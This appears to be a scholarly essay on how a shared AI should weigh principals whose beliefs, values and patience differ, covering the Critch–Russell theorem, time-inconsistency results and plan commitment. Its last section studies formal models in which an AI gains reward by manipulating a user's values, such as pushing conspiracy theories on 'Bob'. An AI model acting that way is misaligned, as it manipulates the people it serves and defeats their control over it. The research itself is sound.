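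If the seats were frozen, the oracle's answer would change nothing, and neither delegate would give up anything to hear it. This is a serious objection to freezing the weights for one person, because doing so would make further ethical reflection pointless. The objection applies only partly to several people. Ada isn't certain that further reflection would favour forests, and if she suspects it wouldn't, she may prefer not to reflect further.

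### Delegates who expect their contracts to hold

Delegates may have little reason to give something up now for a later favour if debts shrink when a theory loses support and the terms can be revised in hindsight. Lloyd stipulates that delegates believe contracts about future choices "will be rigorously enforced". At the next choice, however, a new model replaces the old one, with new credences, new evidence and delegates who hold the same belief about the choices after that. He points out that this isn't inconsistent, because each model serves only to settle the choice at hand. But the delegates are often wrong about what will happen, and the device works only if they never find out, as with the sham lottery in Bostrom's parliament.

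Suppose land is cheap this year, so Ben lets Ada put the whole budget into forests, and she promises him the whole of next year's for clinics. If promises lost force whenever the person who was owed something changed his mind, Ada would have a reason to talk Ben out of wanting clinics before next year. Ben could see that coming, so he would insist on his half now or ask for some security, and in many cases they would not make the trade. In "Priorities", Ada and Ben get 1,100 points each if they trade and 750 each if they don't.

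One can reply that theories, unlike people, can't be wronged. This applies to a theory that gave way and got nothing back as much as to the theory Kira dropped. The reply seems right, and it explains why fooling imaginary delegates is harmless but lying to Ben is not, and why Tom still owes Eve her million.

Even so, it doesn't fully defend Lloyd's rule. The woman in "Risk" is a real person who has to live with the whole sequence of choices. At the start she takes T₁ as seriously as T₂. She gives up 50 points by T₁'s standards for a later benefit, and if she knows that she follows Lloyd's rule, she can foresee that most of the benefit won't arrive. That seems unfair to T₁ by her own standards, and she could object to it without supposing that she has wronged a theory. She might try to bind her later self, but under the rule her later self should disregard the attempt.

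A claim in Lloyd's model belongs to a theory, so it makes sense for it to fade as her credence in that theory does. But in a deal between people, the claim belongs to a person. If Ben comes to care about schools instead of clinics, clinics lose their advocate, but he is still owed 100 units from next year's budget. He would naturally get the money and spend it on schools. Ada might object if she would never have made the deal for schools, and they could have limited his choice at the start, but Lloyd's argument gives her no reason to pay him less.

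So his case for following present views suggests that the shared AI should use each principal's share for what that principal now cares about, which is one half of the tracking rule. It doesn't support letting the size of the share, or a debt between principals, change whenever a principal changes their mind.

### Weight for past and future selves

Lloyd assumes that only the present view has authority. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person over time more like a group. Her past, present and future selves may value different things, and Pettigrew argues that she should choose by a weighted average of their values, which can give past selves some weight.

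For Ada in the third year, this would mean a compromise with herself. Her earlier self would put her half of the budget, 50 units, into forests, while her present self would put 25 units into forests and 25 into clinics. With logarithmic curves and equal weights for the two selves, forests get 37.5 units. If she also expects to care only about clinics in a few years and gives that future self equal weight, forests get 25. So the outcome depends heavily on how much weight each self gets, and Ada is no more neutral about that than Ben would be.

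One reason to give a past self weight is that she may have made sacrifices that only make sense if someone carries on with the project. Suppose Ada spent ten years turning down better jobs to work on a forest reserve. If she drops forests the day she loses interest, those years are largely wasted by the standards she held at the time. Many people feel some pull from this kind of reason when they keep up a dead parent's garden, and it would be odd to feel it for a parent but not at all for one's own past self. However, someone who gave ten years to a cult doesn't seem to owe it any more time.

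Whether seats should follow present credences depends largely on the kind of change. If Ada's credence in a theory fell because she heard a good argument against it, her earlier self was missing something, and her old opinion deserves almost no weight. Lloyd writes about credences, so he has this kind of change in mind, and his argument seems stronger for such cases. Pettigrew is concerned with changes in what a person values, which need not correct any mistake. A woman who loved mountains at twenty and loves cities at fifty wasn't wrong at twenty. It is harder to say why her tastes at fifty should govern everything, except that she is the one choosing at that age.

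Past credences are also less like past evidence than Lloyd's parallel suggests. What a person knows today normally includes what she knew last year, so her present evidence is a better guide and she loses little by setting the old evidence aside. Moral credences don't necessarily improve in this way, since they can change because she has forgotten an argument, made new friends or listened for months to a persuasive AI. If Ada's long conversations with the shared AI weakened a view she had thought through carefully, her earlier credences may be better founded than her present ones. Recomputing every past bargain from her present credences would then introduce the error into those bargains too.

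## A theorem on beliefs: weights that move as predictions come true or fail

Lloyd's imaginary delegates share one woman's evidence, so they never disagree about what is likely to happen. But Ada and Ben may disagree about next year's rainfall or even about each other. If they agreed on all the facts, a fixed pair of weights would be enough, as the economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955.

Harsanyi assumed that Ada, Ben and the AI all rank gambles by expected utility. He also assumed that the AI is indifferent between two gambles whenever Ada and Ben both are, a condition that *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) calls Pareto indifference. The AI's score for a gamble can then depend only on Ada's and Ben's expected utilities. The AI's score for a lottery between two gambles must also be the average of their scores, weighted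 by the chances, so the AI's score must be a weighted sum of Ada's and Ben's expected utilities. The weights stay the same whatever has happened so far.

Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should consider each equally likely. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that AI researchers often cite his theorem to justify combining people's preferences, and that the theorem requires everyone to hold the same beliefs.

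### The cake bet

Critch and Russell drop that requirement. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

An even split is worth 20 to each of them. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet on the colour, so both prefer it to sharing.

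The general theorem follows from writing out what each party expects at the start. Alice's expected utility is a sum over everything the robot might observe, in which she multiplies the probability she gives each observation by what she would then expect from the robot's response. With starting weights w_A and w_B, each possible observation *o* therefore contributes

w_A·P_A(o)·E_A[U_A | o] + w_B·P_B(o)·E_B[U_B | o].

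The robot's actions after seeing a red cake affect only the red term, so it can maximise each term separately. Once it has seen *o*, it acts as if Alice's weight were w_A·P_A(o) and Bob's were w_B·P_B(o). Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it follows this rule at every step for some pair of starting weights. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party.

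If the starting weights are equal, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Without the common factor of 0.5, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

A robot that kept its weights fixed after looking at the cake could not do this. The colour doesn't change what cake is worth to anyone, so the robot would make the same choice for a red cake as for a green one:

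| Alice's fixed weight | The robot's choice | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

If Alice's weight is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would never get more than half. Likewise, if her weight is 2/3, Bob would never get more than half. No single weight lets the robot give the whole cake sometimes to Alice and sometimes to Bob, because that weight would have to be both at least 2/3 and at most 1/3.

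This is consistent with the earlier result that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum. If the robot compares whole plans before seeing the cake, equal weights favour the bet by 27 to 20. The weights need to move only if the robot waits to decide until it has seen the cake.

### A run of wet years

With logarithmic curves, the two sides bet less than the whole cake. Suppose Ada thinks next year has an 80% chance of being wet, Ben thinks 40%, and the weather doesn't affect what money can do for Ada's forests or Ben's clinics. They start with equal weights. After a wet year the weights are 0.8 to 0.4, so forests get 67 of the 100 units. After a dry year they are 0.2 to 0.6, so forests get 25. Given their own beliefs, Ada and Ben each value this deal about as much as a guaranteed 54 or 55 units for their cause, compared with 50 under an equal split.

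If they expect the same odds every year and the next three years are all wet, the weights reach 8 to 1 and forests get 89. Critch told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2020) that this is like a small bet settled at every step, so someone with very inaccurate beliefs keeps losing influence as long as the system runs.

Shifting weights in this way can still reward people for misstating their beliefs. Ada does slightly better by claiming to be only 60% sure of rain. Forests would then get 60 units in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, which by her real beliefs is as good as a guaranteed 55.3 units, compared with 54.8 if she is honest. Critch, Russell and Nishant Desai later presented another version of the theorem, and one referee in NIPS's reviews of the paper (2018) suggested that it removes the motive to cheat, since a principal gains by supplying a model that predicts well. But *Toward negotiable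 reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists honest reporting among the problems still to be solved.

### Predictions move the weights, but values stay fixed

If Ada comes to care about clinics, nothing in the formula changes. U_A is her utility function from when she signed, and the AI keeps using it however much her weight rises or falls. The theorem therefore does not support a rule that resets the weights when a principal's values change.

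Ada's skill at predicting rain is no evidence that forests matter more than clinics, even though the weights behave just like credences. Critch points out that an efficient agent acts as if it were unsure whether it is in a world where Alice's beliefs are true and her utility function is the correct one to pursue, or in a world where the same holds for Bob. A red cake makes Alice's world more likely, so her values gain weight along with her beliefs. Critch calls this link between facts and values a fiction, though he suggests that someone who worked roughly this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

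The theorem even allows a policy that ignores Bob entirely, if his starting weight is zero. It also doesn't cover people who change their beliefs by thinking, without observing anything new. Critch told Filan that this is a major shortcoming, and it matters here because people often change their minds this way.

### Shared and unshared evidence

Lloyd would split the red cake. His rule forbids delegates to profit from outdated evidence, so they would divide the cake as they would have agreed to if they had always known its colour and had nothing to bet on.

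Part of this difference arises because Alice and Bob have different evidence. Suppose Alice was confident only because she had seen the baker's order. If she tells Bob, both will expect a red cake with the same probability. Their weights will then stay equal when it arrives, and the robot will split the cake, just as Lloyd would. But Alice has a reason to keep quiet, since she expects more from the bet. Critch suggests that the parties might trade information for weight, so that Bob would give up some of his influence to learn what she knows.

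Sharing evidence doesn't always produce agreement. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly keep disagreeing, but Critch considers his assumptions very unrealistic for people with different genes and cultures. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have heard each other out and still disagree.

Evidence does not explain the rest of the difference. In Lloyd's case "Risk", both delegates put the chance of the extra money at 20%, so their deal was insurance rather than a bet between people who disagreed. Lloyd still rewrites the deal afterwards, whereas Critch and Russell's agent carries out the plan that the parties chose at the start.

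### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet, but only because at least one of them has badly misjudged the odds. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement has no moral force, because people's preferences bind an observer only together with the reasons behind them. Another example is two men who agree to a duel because each expects to win. If Mongin is right, the theorem's main premise is too strong, because it requires the robot to take every opportunity that looks good to both parties at the start.

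*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a narrower test. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single belief exists under which they all still would. A computer scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success can therefore sell half the profit to an investor who puts the chance at 30%, because both would still accept the deal if the investor shared her belief. The cake bet fails the test because Alice prefers it to an even split only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if that chance is below 1/3.

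An older proposal changes what the robot believes. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) weakens the unanimity condition so that society's probabilities and utilities are each a weighted average of its members'. With equal weights, the robot would put the chance of red at 50%. The bet would then be worth 15 to each party, so the robot would split the cake and its weights would never move, even though Alice and Bob would both have preferred a different robot.

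*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* gives a serious argument for letting people bet. It considers a regulator who meets three conditions. The regulator allows trades between people with identical beliefs, allows several unrelated trades of that kind made side by side, and, whenever it allows two unrelated trades together, allows each one alone. The only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade, so anyone who wants to forbid the cake bet has to reject at least one of them.

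Betting seems most objectionable when the parties don't realise they are doing it. Critch told Filan that he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation, and he worries that people could accept terms that look excellent given their mistaken beliefs and end up badly hurt. The problem is worse if a shared AI knows more than its principals. If the robot has seen the baker's order and Bob hasn't, carrying out the bet amounts to giving Alice the cake. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* raises this objection and recommends bringing the principals' probabilities together. For Ada and Ben, this would mean that the AI shows them both the weather forecast before they sign.

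Economists have continued to work on the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) still traces the impossibility results in this area to differences in taste and belief that happen to cancel out. AI researchers had done much less by the time of the interview, when Critch reported scattered interest in the theorem but not much follow-up work.

### Betting on a change of values

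One can extend Critch and Russell's formula to bets on the principals' own future values, which they don't discuss, by treating a change of values as one more thing the AI might observe. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 10% chance that she will have stopped caring about forests in three years, and Ben thinks there is a 40% chance. They start with equal weights and logarithmic utility curves. If she still cares about forests then, the ratio of Ada's weight to Ben's becomes 0.9 to 0.6, and forests get 60 units. If she has stopped caring, the ratio becomes 0.1 to 0.4, and forests get 20. Judged by the values they hold at signing, both prefer these terms to a fixed 50 units for forests.

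These terms keep Ada's reduced share in forests even if she has turned to schools. Letting the share follow her new values would give a worse result. The Ada who signs gets nothing she wants from money that a later Ada will spend on schools, so an efficient agreement would give Ben the whole budget if she changes. Her later self, who wasn't there to object, would then have no say. Principals who write contingent terms of this kind should probably guarantee their later selves a minimum share.

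Betting on a cake's colour also doesn't change the colour. This bet, however, would give Ben another reason to talk Ada out of caring about forests, and she could hide the change if he succeeded.

### When the loser wants to reopen the deal

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob will want half of it. If he can insist on an even split whenever he loses, while Alice has to accept her own losses, the bet is worth only 0.9 × 20 = 18 to her, and she does better by sharing from the start. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled.

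*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes a simulation of how this shift in weights looks to the principal who loses influence. An agent moved across a grid on behalf of two principals who wanted it to reach different goals. The first believed that every move would succeed, and the second that a fifth of moves would slip. In a world without slips, the agent initially headed for the second principal's goal. It turned towards the first principal's goal after eight successful moves, which the second principal had given a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Her estimate of her future reward stayed high until that turn and then dropped sharply. In a slippery world, the first move slipped, and the principal who had ruled out slips immediately lost all influence.

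The simulated principals never revised their beliefs, so the second one would have seen only a run of bad luck and an agent that had deserted her. A real person might instead accept that she was wrong, but losing a bet she understood is a poor reason to reopen it. She has a much better reason if the other side hid evidence from her or nobody told her that the terms included a bet.

Even people who understand the terms may not want them. Another NIPS referee doubted that principals would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favours somebody else. Critch would add fairness as a constraint, though he doesn't say what form it should take. Ada and Ben could, for example, agree never to give either cause less than 25 units. This would leave their first-year terms unchanged and stop three wet years from reducing clinics to 11. Both would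 expect slightly less from the deal at the start, but Ben would have less reason to walk out in the fourth year.

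## Time inconsistency: long-term plans when the weights change midway

Ada and Ben can redraw a yearly split of money without much waste, but half of a project that takes several years may be worth nothing. Suppose the AI can create a forest reserve by buying land in two instalments, with money that would otherwise go to clinics. Ben's goal loses 20 units in the first year and 40 in the second. Ada's goal gains 100 units when the reserve is complete and nothing before then. If every unit is worth as much as the last and the weights are equal, the project is worth 50 − 30 = 20, so the AI starts it.

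Before the second year, Ada comes to care about clinics as much as forests. She keeps half the say, so under tracking weights the weight on forests falls to 0.25 and that on clinics rises to 0.75. The AI can't get the first 20 units back, so they no longer affect the choice. Finishing is worth 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 40 = 25 − 30 = −5, so the AI stops. Clinics have lost 20 units and forests have gained nothing, so never starting would have been better for clinics and no worse for forests.

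The AI might foresee this shift in the weights. Let p be the chance that it happens before the second year. Judged by the original weights, a finished reserve is worth 20 and an abandoned one is worth −0.5 × 20 = −10. Starting is therefore worth 20(1 − p) − 10p = 20 − 30p, which is positive only if p is below two thirds. The limit is lower for a less valuable project. If the reserve gave forests 70 units instead of 100, it would be one third.

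Ada wanted the reserve before she changed her mind, and she still wants it. Her new values count both causes equally, so finishing it is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to her. The AI abandons it anyway because tracking weights again count clinics twice.

Governments leave many projects unfinished. In *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, Williams (2016) compiled records of over 14,000 small projects, such as schools and clinics, that started in Ghana between 2011 and 2013, most of them run by local governments. He estimates that about a third were never finished, and that these used nearly a fifth of local governments' capital spending, enough to build 667 three-room schools a year. In a policy brief, Williams (2015) reports that the average project was supposed to take five months, but only 45.8% were complete after a year.

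The evidence fitted an account in which local politicians struck bargains over which communities would get projects and then failed to keep them. Corruption and vote-seeking did not explain the pattern well. The politicians' values needn't have changed, since a shift in the balance between the parties is enough to leave a school half-built.

### Reversals when nobody changes their mind

Time inconsistency means abandoning a plan that was best when it was made, even though nothing unforeseen has happened in the world. A shared AI can do this when some of its principals are more patient than others, even if none of their values have changed.

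Suppose for the moment that Ada and Ben both care only about clinics. Ada's yearly discount factor is 0.9, so a unit next year is worth 0.9 of a unit now to her. Ben's is 0.5. The AI gives them equal weights and can provide either 10 units now or 13 next year. Waiting is worth 13 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 9.1, so the AI provides the 10 units now.

Suppose the AI plans today for the same choice in years five and six. Today, 10 units in year five are worth 10 × (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2, or about 3.11, and 13 units in year six are worth 13 × (0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶)/2, or about 3.56. The AI therefore plans to wait. But in year five the choice is the same as it was at the start, so an AI that still uses equal weights takes the 10.

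Ben would take the 10 in any year, and Ada would always wait. From five years away, a unit in year five is worth only 0.03 to Ben and 0.59 to Ada, so he hardly cares about either option and her preference determines the plan. By the time the AI has to carry out the plan, Ben cares fully about the choice.

One might hope that a cleverer formula than a weighted sum would avoid the problem. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that none does. They consider a group whose members share one stream of consumption. Each member values the stream by adding up her satisfaction in every period, discounted at a constant rate. The group ranks streams with a collective utility function, which has to satisfy three conditions:

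- If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- The function is smooth (twice continuously differentiable).
- The ranking of two streams stays the same when both move back by one period, and it ignores any period in which the two streams are identical. Jackson and Yariv call this time consistency.

If all the members have different discount factors, the only functions that meet these conditions copy the preferences of a single member.

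In their example of why averaging people's patience fails, one member cares only about the first year and another counts all years equally, so their discount factors are 0 and 1. The group has 10 units in each of three years and could switch to 11, 4 and 16. The first member gains a unit in the first year, and the second gains a unit in total, so both want to switch. A group that used the average factor of 0.5 would refuse, because it would score the old stream at 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 and the new one at 11 + 2 + 4 = 17. An average factor does work over only two periods, because the group can disagree with both members only when there is a middle period that both are willing to sacrifice.

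Voting doesn't help either. Suppose there is a third member whose discount factor really is 0.5, and a third stream of 12, 4 and 13. Majority preferences then form a cycle, because two of the three members prefer 11, 4, 16 to the original stream, two prefer 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16, and two prefer the original stream to 12, 4, 13. Jackson and Yariv show that majority rule generally produces such cycles unless most members share a discount factor or the options are very limited.

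The word "dictatorial" makes their theorem sound a little worse than it is. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, points out that always adopting the median member's patience would count as dictatorial, even though a different group would have a different median. He also describes how Feng and Ke (2018) avoid the theorem's conclusion by weakening the first condition, so that the group must follow its members only when they would also all agree at every later date. The group no longer has to switch to 11, 4 and 16, because in the second year the impatient member will want 10 units and get 4. If members differ only in patience, the group can then use any constant discount factor above that of its least patient member without ignoring anybody. This gives the principals' future selves a say, so the AI has to know what those selves will want.

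### Weights that depend on the date

Millner and Heal (2018) reply more directly in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, arguing that Jackson and Yariv's third condition requires more than keeping to one's plans. They distinguish three properties. Preferences are time consistent if the plan that looks best today still looks best tomorrow. They are stationary if, on any given day, postponing two options equally never changes which is better. They are time invariant if the ranking of options at given delays from the present doesn't depend on the date. Any two of these properties imply the third. A group that takes account of different discount factors can't be stationary, so it must give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv had assumed invariance without emphasizing it.

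If the group gives up invariance, it can keep to its plans. Each year, the AI multiplies every principal's weight by that principal's discount factor and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Ada's share rises from 50% to 64% after one year and 76% after two. By year five it is 0.9⁵/(0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵), or about 95%, and the AI waits for the 13 units as planned. Any share above 67% would lead to that choice, but only the updated share makes the AI rank all its other year-five options as it did at the start.

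Millner and Heal show that these weights, which seem to push Ben out, are equivalent to fixed weights on each person's whole life since the agreement began, including the years past. In their example, twin sisters inherit a fortune at 60. A planner divides it equally and returns ten years later to find that one sister has spent most of her half while the other has saved. If the planner applied the original equal weights to the remaining money, he would take some of the thrifty sister's savings and give it to the other. Most people would find this unfair, which is a good reason to prefer consistency when the same people remain throughout.

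The reasoning is weaker when the people change. Millner and Heal's other example is a country that discovers oil, where each generation must decide how much to extract. Each generation will probably weigh its own views afresh, whatever earlier ones planned, so time invariance describes this case better. A family's AI is closer to the twins example, while an AI that serves a charity with a changing board is closer to the oil example.

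Some evidence from households supports the reply. Adams and colleagues (2014) rejected the idea that couples spend as if they shared one discount factor and fixed weights. Millner and Heal read the results as showing that much of the spending fits a consistent plan in which the weights change with the date.

Dated weights would not have saved the forest reserve, though, because their schedule depends only on how patient the principals were at the start, and Ada's values changed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* derives the same schedule for AI agents and warns that strict consistency lets the preferences of the first period decide everything that follows. This may suit two people whose values never change, but for anyone else it amounts to freezing the weights.

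### Sixty planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others who differ in patience. Sixty participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. The experimenters used coloured tokens to represent different periods instead of making anyone wait for money. A later period's token was worth less to members with a lower discount factor. In the main sessions, participants saw only the resulting payoffs. Each choice determined another participant's payment, not the chooser's.

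In one choice, the group could have 105 tokens immediately or 160 a period later. The three members would receive 105, 105 and 80 cents from the earlier option and 32, 144 and 80 from the later one. When both options were delayed by a period, the payoffs became 21, 95 and 80 for the earlier option and 6, 130 and 80 for the later one. The earlier option had the higher total before the delay (290 to 256), and the later option had the higher total after it (216 to 196). More than a third of participants switched from the earlier option to the later one accordingly. Across three such comparisons, 75% showed a present bias, meaning they were less patient about immediate rewards than distant ones. One of the 60 participants was consistent throughout. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also seemed to dislike inequality.

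Millner and Heal object that nobody in this experiment abandoned a plan. Participants made one-off choices between fixed schedules. To test consistency, an experimenter would have to let the first period pass and then ask the same person to choose again. This seems right, so the experiment shows a failure of stationarity, which any planner who takes both kinds of member seriously should display. The result still matters for a shared AI, because one trained on people's judgements about fair compromises would probably learn the same pattern. It would then reverse its plans unless it kept track of the date.

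### A hotel that never gets its renovation

An AI's memory is important here. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that serves several principals with different discount factors and tries to maximise the sum of their discounted payoffs. In the main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it, which costs each of them $1 million in the year of the work and raises their earnings to $6 million a year from then on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would.

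Their formula gives the following values, in millions of dollars:

| When the AI renovates | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years and then renovate. But an AI that replans every year with equal weights will never renovate, because the table is the same each year and waiting two more years always looks best. Foreseeing this doesn't help, since at equal weights renovating at once is worth less than never renovating, so the AI won't choose to renovate in any year.

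Bahmani and colleagues prove that the agent can always achieve the highest sum with a strategy that depends only on the current situation and the number of steps taken so far. In the hotel example, the agent needs to count two years, because Alice's weight is then four times Bob's, the ratio at which renovating becomes the best choice. The count serves the same purpose as Millner and Heal's dated weights. An agent without a counter can do better than never renovating if it renovates with a probability of one in four each year. Its expected sum is then 13.67, which is still short of 14.11.

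The best strategy can also be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem, as long as the discount factors aren't too close together. Restricting the agent to strategies that ignore elapsed time makes the search NP-hard and the outcome worse. But after some finite number of steps, the best strategy follows the most patient principal's preferences and uses the others' only to break ties. Someone as impatient as Bob should know this before he signs. The sum also uses the values that Alice and Bob report at the start, so the counter protects their plan from differences in patience but not from a later change in their values.

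### Keeping a plan without freezing the weights

An obvious remedy for the forest reserve is to make the AI finish what it starts. Districts in Ghana built similar projects with money from two funds, one of which had such a rule. Districts could allocate money from the central government's fund as they chose. The other fund, financed mostly by foreign donors, required them to budget for completing existing projects before starting new ones, or risk losing future payments. The same politicians and officials ran both. Williams found that donor-funded projects were significantly more likely to be completed, even after controlling for district and year, project type, contractor and community. The gap was largest where party and ethnic divisions made bargains hard to keep, and it vanished in homogeneous districts. The two funds may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would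 expect if the rule worked as a commitment.

Such a commitment sacrifices little for Ada and Ben. Finishing the reserve loses only 5 units by the new weights, while stopping loses 30 by the old ones. The commitment would be much harder to defend if Ada had lost all interest in forests and taken up schools, since the AI would then take another 40 units from clinics for a reserve that neither principal wanted. A better clause would require the AI to finish unless both principals agree to stop. Ada would refuse to stop if she valued both causes. If she preferred schools, she would have no reason to insist on the reserve, although she might demand a payment before agreeing to stop. Someone also has to prevent the two of them from rewriting the clause under pressure, usually through the law.

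Review dates are less rigid. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* tests two versions on an agent that chooses each day between work and play. The agent's best plan is to play today and work every day after that. If it replans each morning with constant weights, it plays every day, which is the worst outcome by its own first-day standards (1.00 instead of 3.20). The first version lets a plan run for a fixed number of days before the weights reset. This keeps most of the value, but the agent plays for another day at every reset.

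In the second version, called historical discounting, the weights change gradually. Each day's weights blend those inherited from the day before with those that fit the agent's present preferences. The paper tests this on a real change of values, in which the agent goes over ten days from wanting to play constantly to wanting to play once every ten days. If the agent inherits 90% of its weights each day, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By first-day standards this is worth 3.105, about 3% less than the original plan, so the agent acts on its new preferences fairly soon and loses little by its old ones. With no inheritance, the figure is 2.635. The numbers are invented and the agent is very simple, but this is one of the few formal treatments that allow both for keeping plans and for changing one's mind.

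Finishing the reserve is worthwhile as long as forests have a weight above 2/7, or about 0.29, so the AI would need to blend only a little over one seventh of the old weight with the new to finish it. Alternatively, Ada and Ben could schedule their review for the end of the second year. This is simpler, but an AI that runs many overlapping projects will almost always have at least one half done.

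They could also choose projects that cost less to stop. A school that opens one classroom at a time is useful even if the money runs out after the first. If the AI could resell the land it bought in the first year for 10 units, an abandoned reserve would cost clinics 10 instead of 20, and starting would be worthwhile for any p below 0.8. But because resale also makes stopping more attractive, the AI would then finish only if the weight on forests stayed above one third, so it would abandon the reserve after some changes of mind that would not otherwise have stopped it.

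Compensation addresses the underlying problem, which is that clinics pay for the reserve and forests get the benefit. Suppose forests' own budget repays clinics as the AI spends the money, 20 units in the first year and 40 in the second. At equal weights the project is still worth 0.5 × (100 − 60) = 20. In the second year, finishing costs forests 40 and brings them 100, and clinics lose nothing, so the AI finishes at any positive weight on forests. Forests need to pay as the work proceeds because, if they owed clinics 60 units after completion and the weights had meanwhile shifted towards forests, the AI would have a reason to withhold the payment.

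If Ada's change of mind stops the project, making her repay clinics for the wasted 20 units would be a worse form of compensation. It seems fair to Ben, but it gives her another reason to hide the change. Repayment along the way doesn't, though it requires the forest budget to have 60 units to spare and the AI to be able to measure the cost in money. If the reserve would flood a village or close the only clinic in a valley, there might be no transfer between budgets that could make up for it, and Ada and Ben would have to decide before the first year whether they are willing to be bound.

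## Formal models of an AI that can change the values it serves

In the example of the forest reserve, the AI could at most foresee Ada's change of mind. An AI that talks with her every week could also cause it. If its reward depends on how well it serves her, it may earn more by changing what she wants than by giving her what she wants now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this problem for a single person.

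Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard tool for planning over time in which an agent moves between states of the world and collects a reward for each action. The standard version has one fixed reward function, but theirs has one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in, and the AI's actions affect which state comes next. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as values, because the methods that learn rewards from people's feedback can't cleanly separate them. Each reward function covers every action, including those the AI might take while the person is in some other state. The model can therefore represent someone objecting today to what an AI would do to him later, even if he would enjoy it by then.

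### How converting Bob pays for itself

In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to push conspiracy theories on a man called Bob. If it does, he believes them at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary state. By his ordinary values, a push is worth −100 and being left alone is worth 10. By a believer's values, a push is worth 100 and being left alone is worth −100.

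Suppose the AI adds up the rewards, judging each step by the values Bob holds at that step. The first push has a reward of −100, and each later push has a reward of 100. Over two steps, pushing totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the difference grows by 90 with each further step. So over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, although he would have rejected the whole plan at the start.

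A longer horizon would outweigh Bob's objection even if he hated the idea enough to rate the first push at −1,000. If ordinary Bob can lower his rating to prevent the conversion, the believer can raise his own to secure it, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never end. Adding up the rewards assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which neither can establish.

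The incentive for an AI to change the values it serves is fairly general. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for cases with two reward functions, no chance events and a change that can't be undone. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. Any one-off loss of reward from making the change becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

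Stopping the AI from planning far ahead rules out slow schemes, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait raises a user's engagement at first but later leaves her disillusioned, and only a system with a longer horizon takes that later effect into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. If a recommender picks each video by predicted watch time for the whole session, and its engineers keep retraining it on the results, under idealised conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead.

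### What counts as influence

Judging whether an AI influenced a person requires a baseline for what would have happened otherwise. The model's baseline is "natural evolution", the probability distribution over the sequences of reward functions that the person would go through if the AI always did nothing. A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

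Because the definition compares probabilities, it doesn't always determine whether a particular change was an induced shift. Suppose Ada has a 10% chance of turning to clinics within three years without the AI and a 40% chance with it. The AI has influenced her, but if she does turn to clinics, she might have done so anyway. If the AI never prevents such a change, three quarters of the changes that happen with it are induced. Estimating these percentages from real data is a separate problem.

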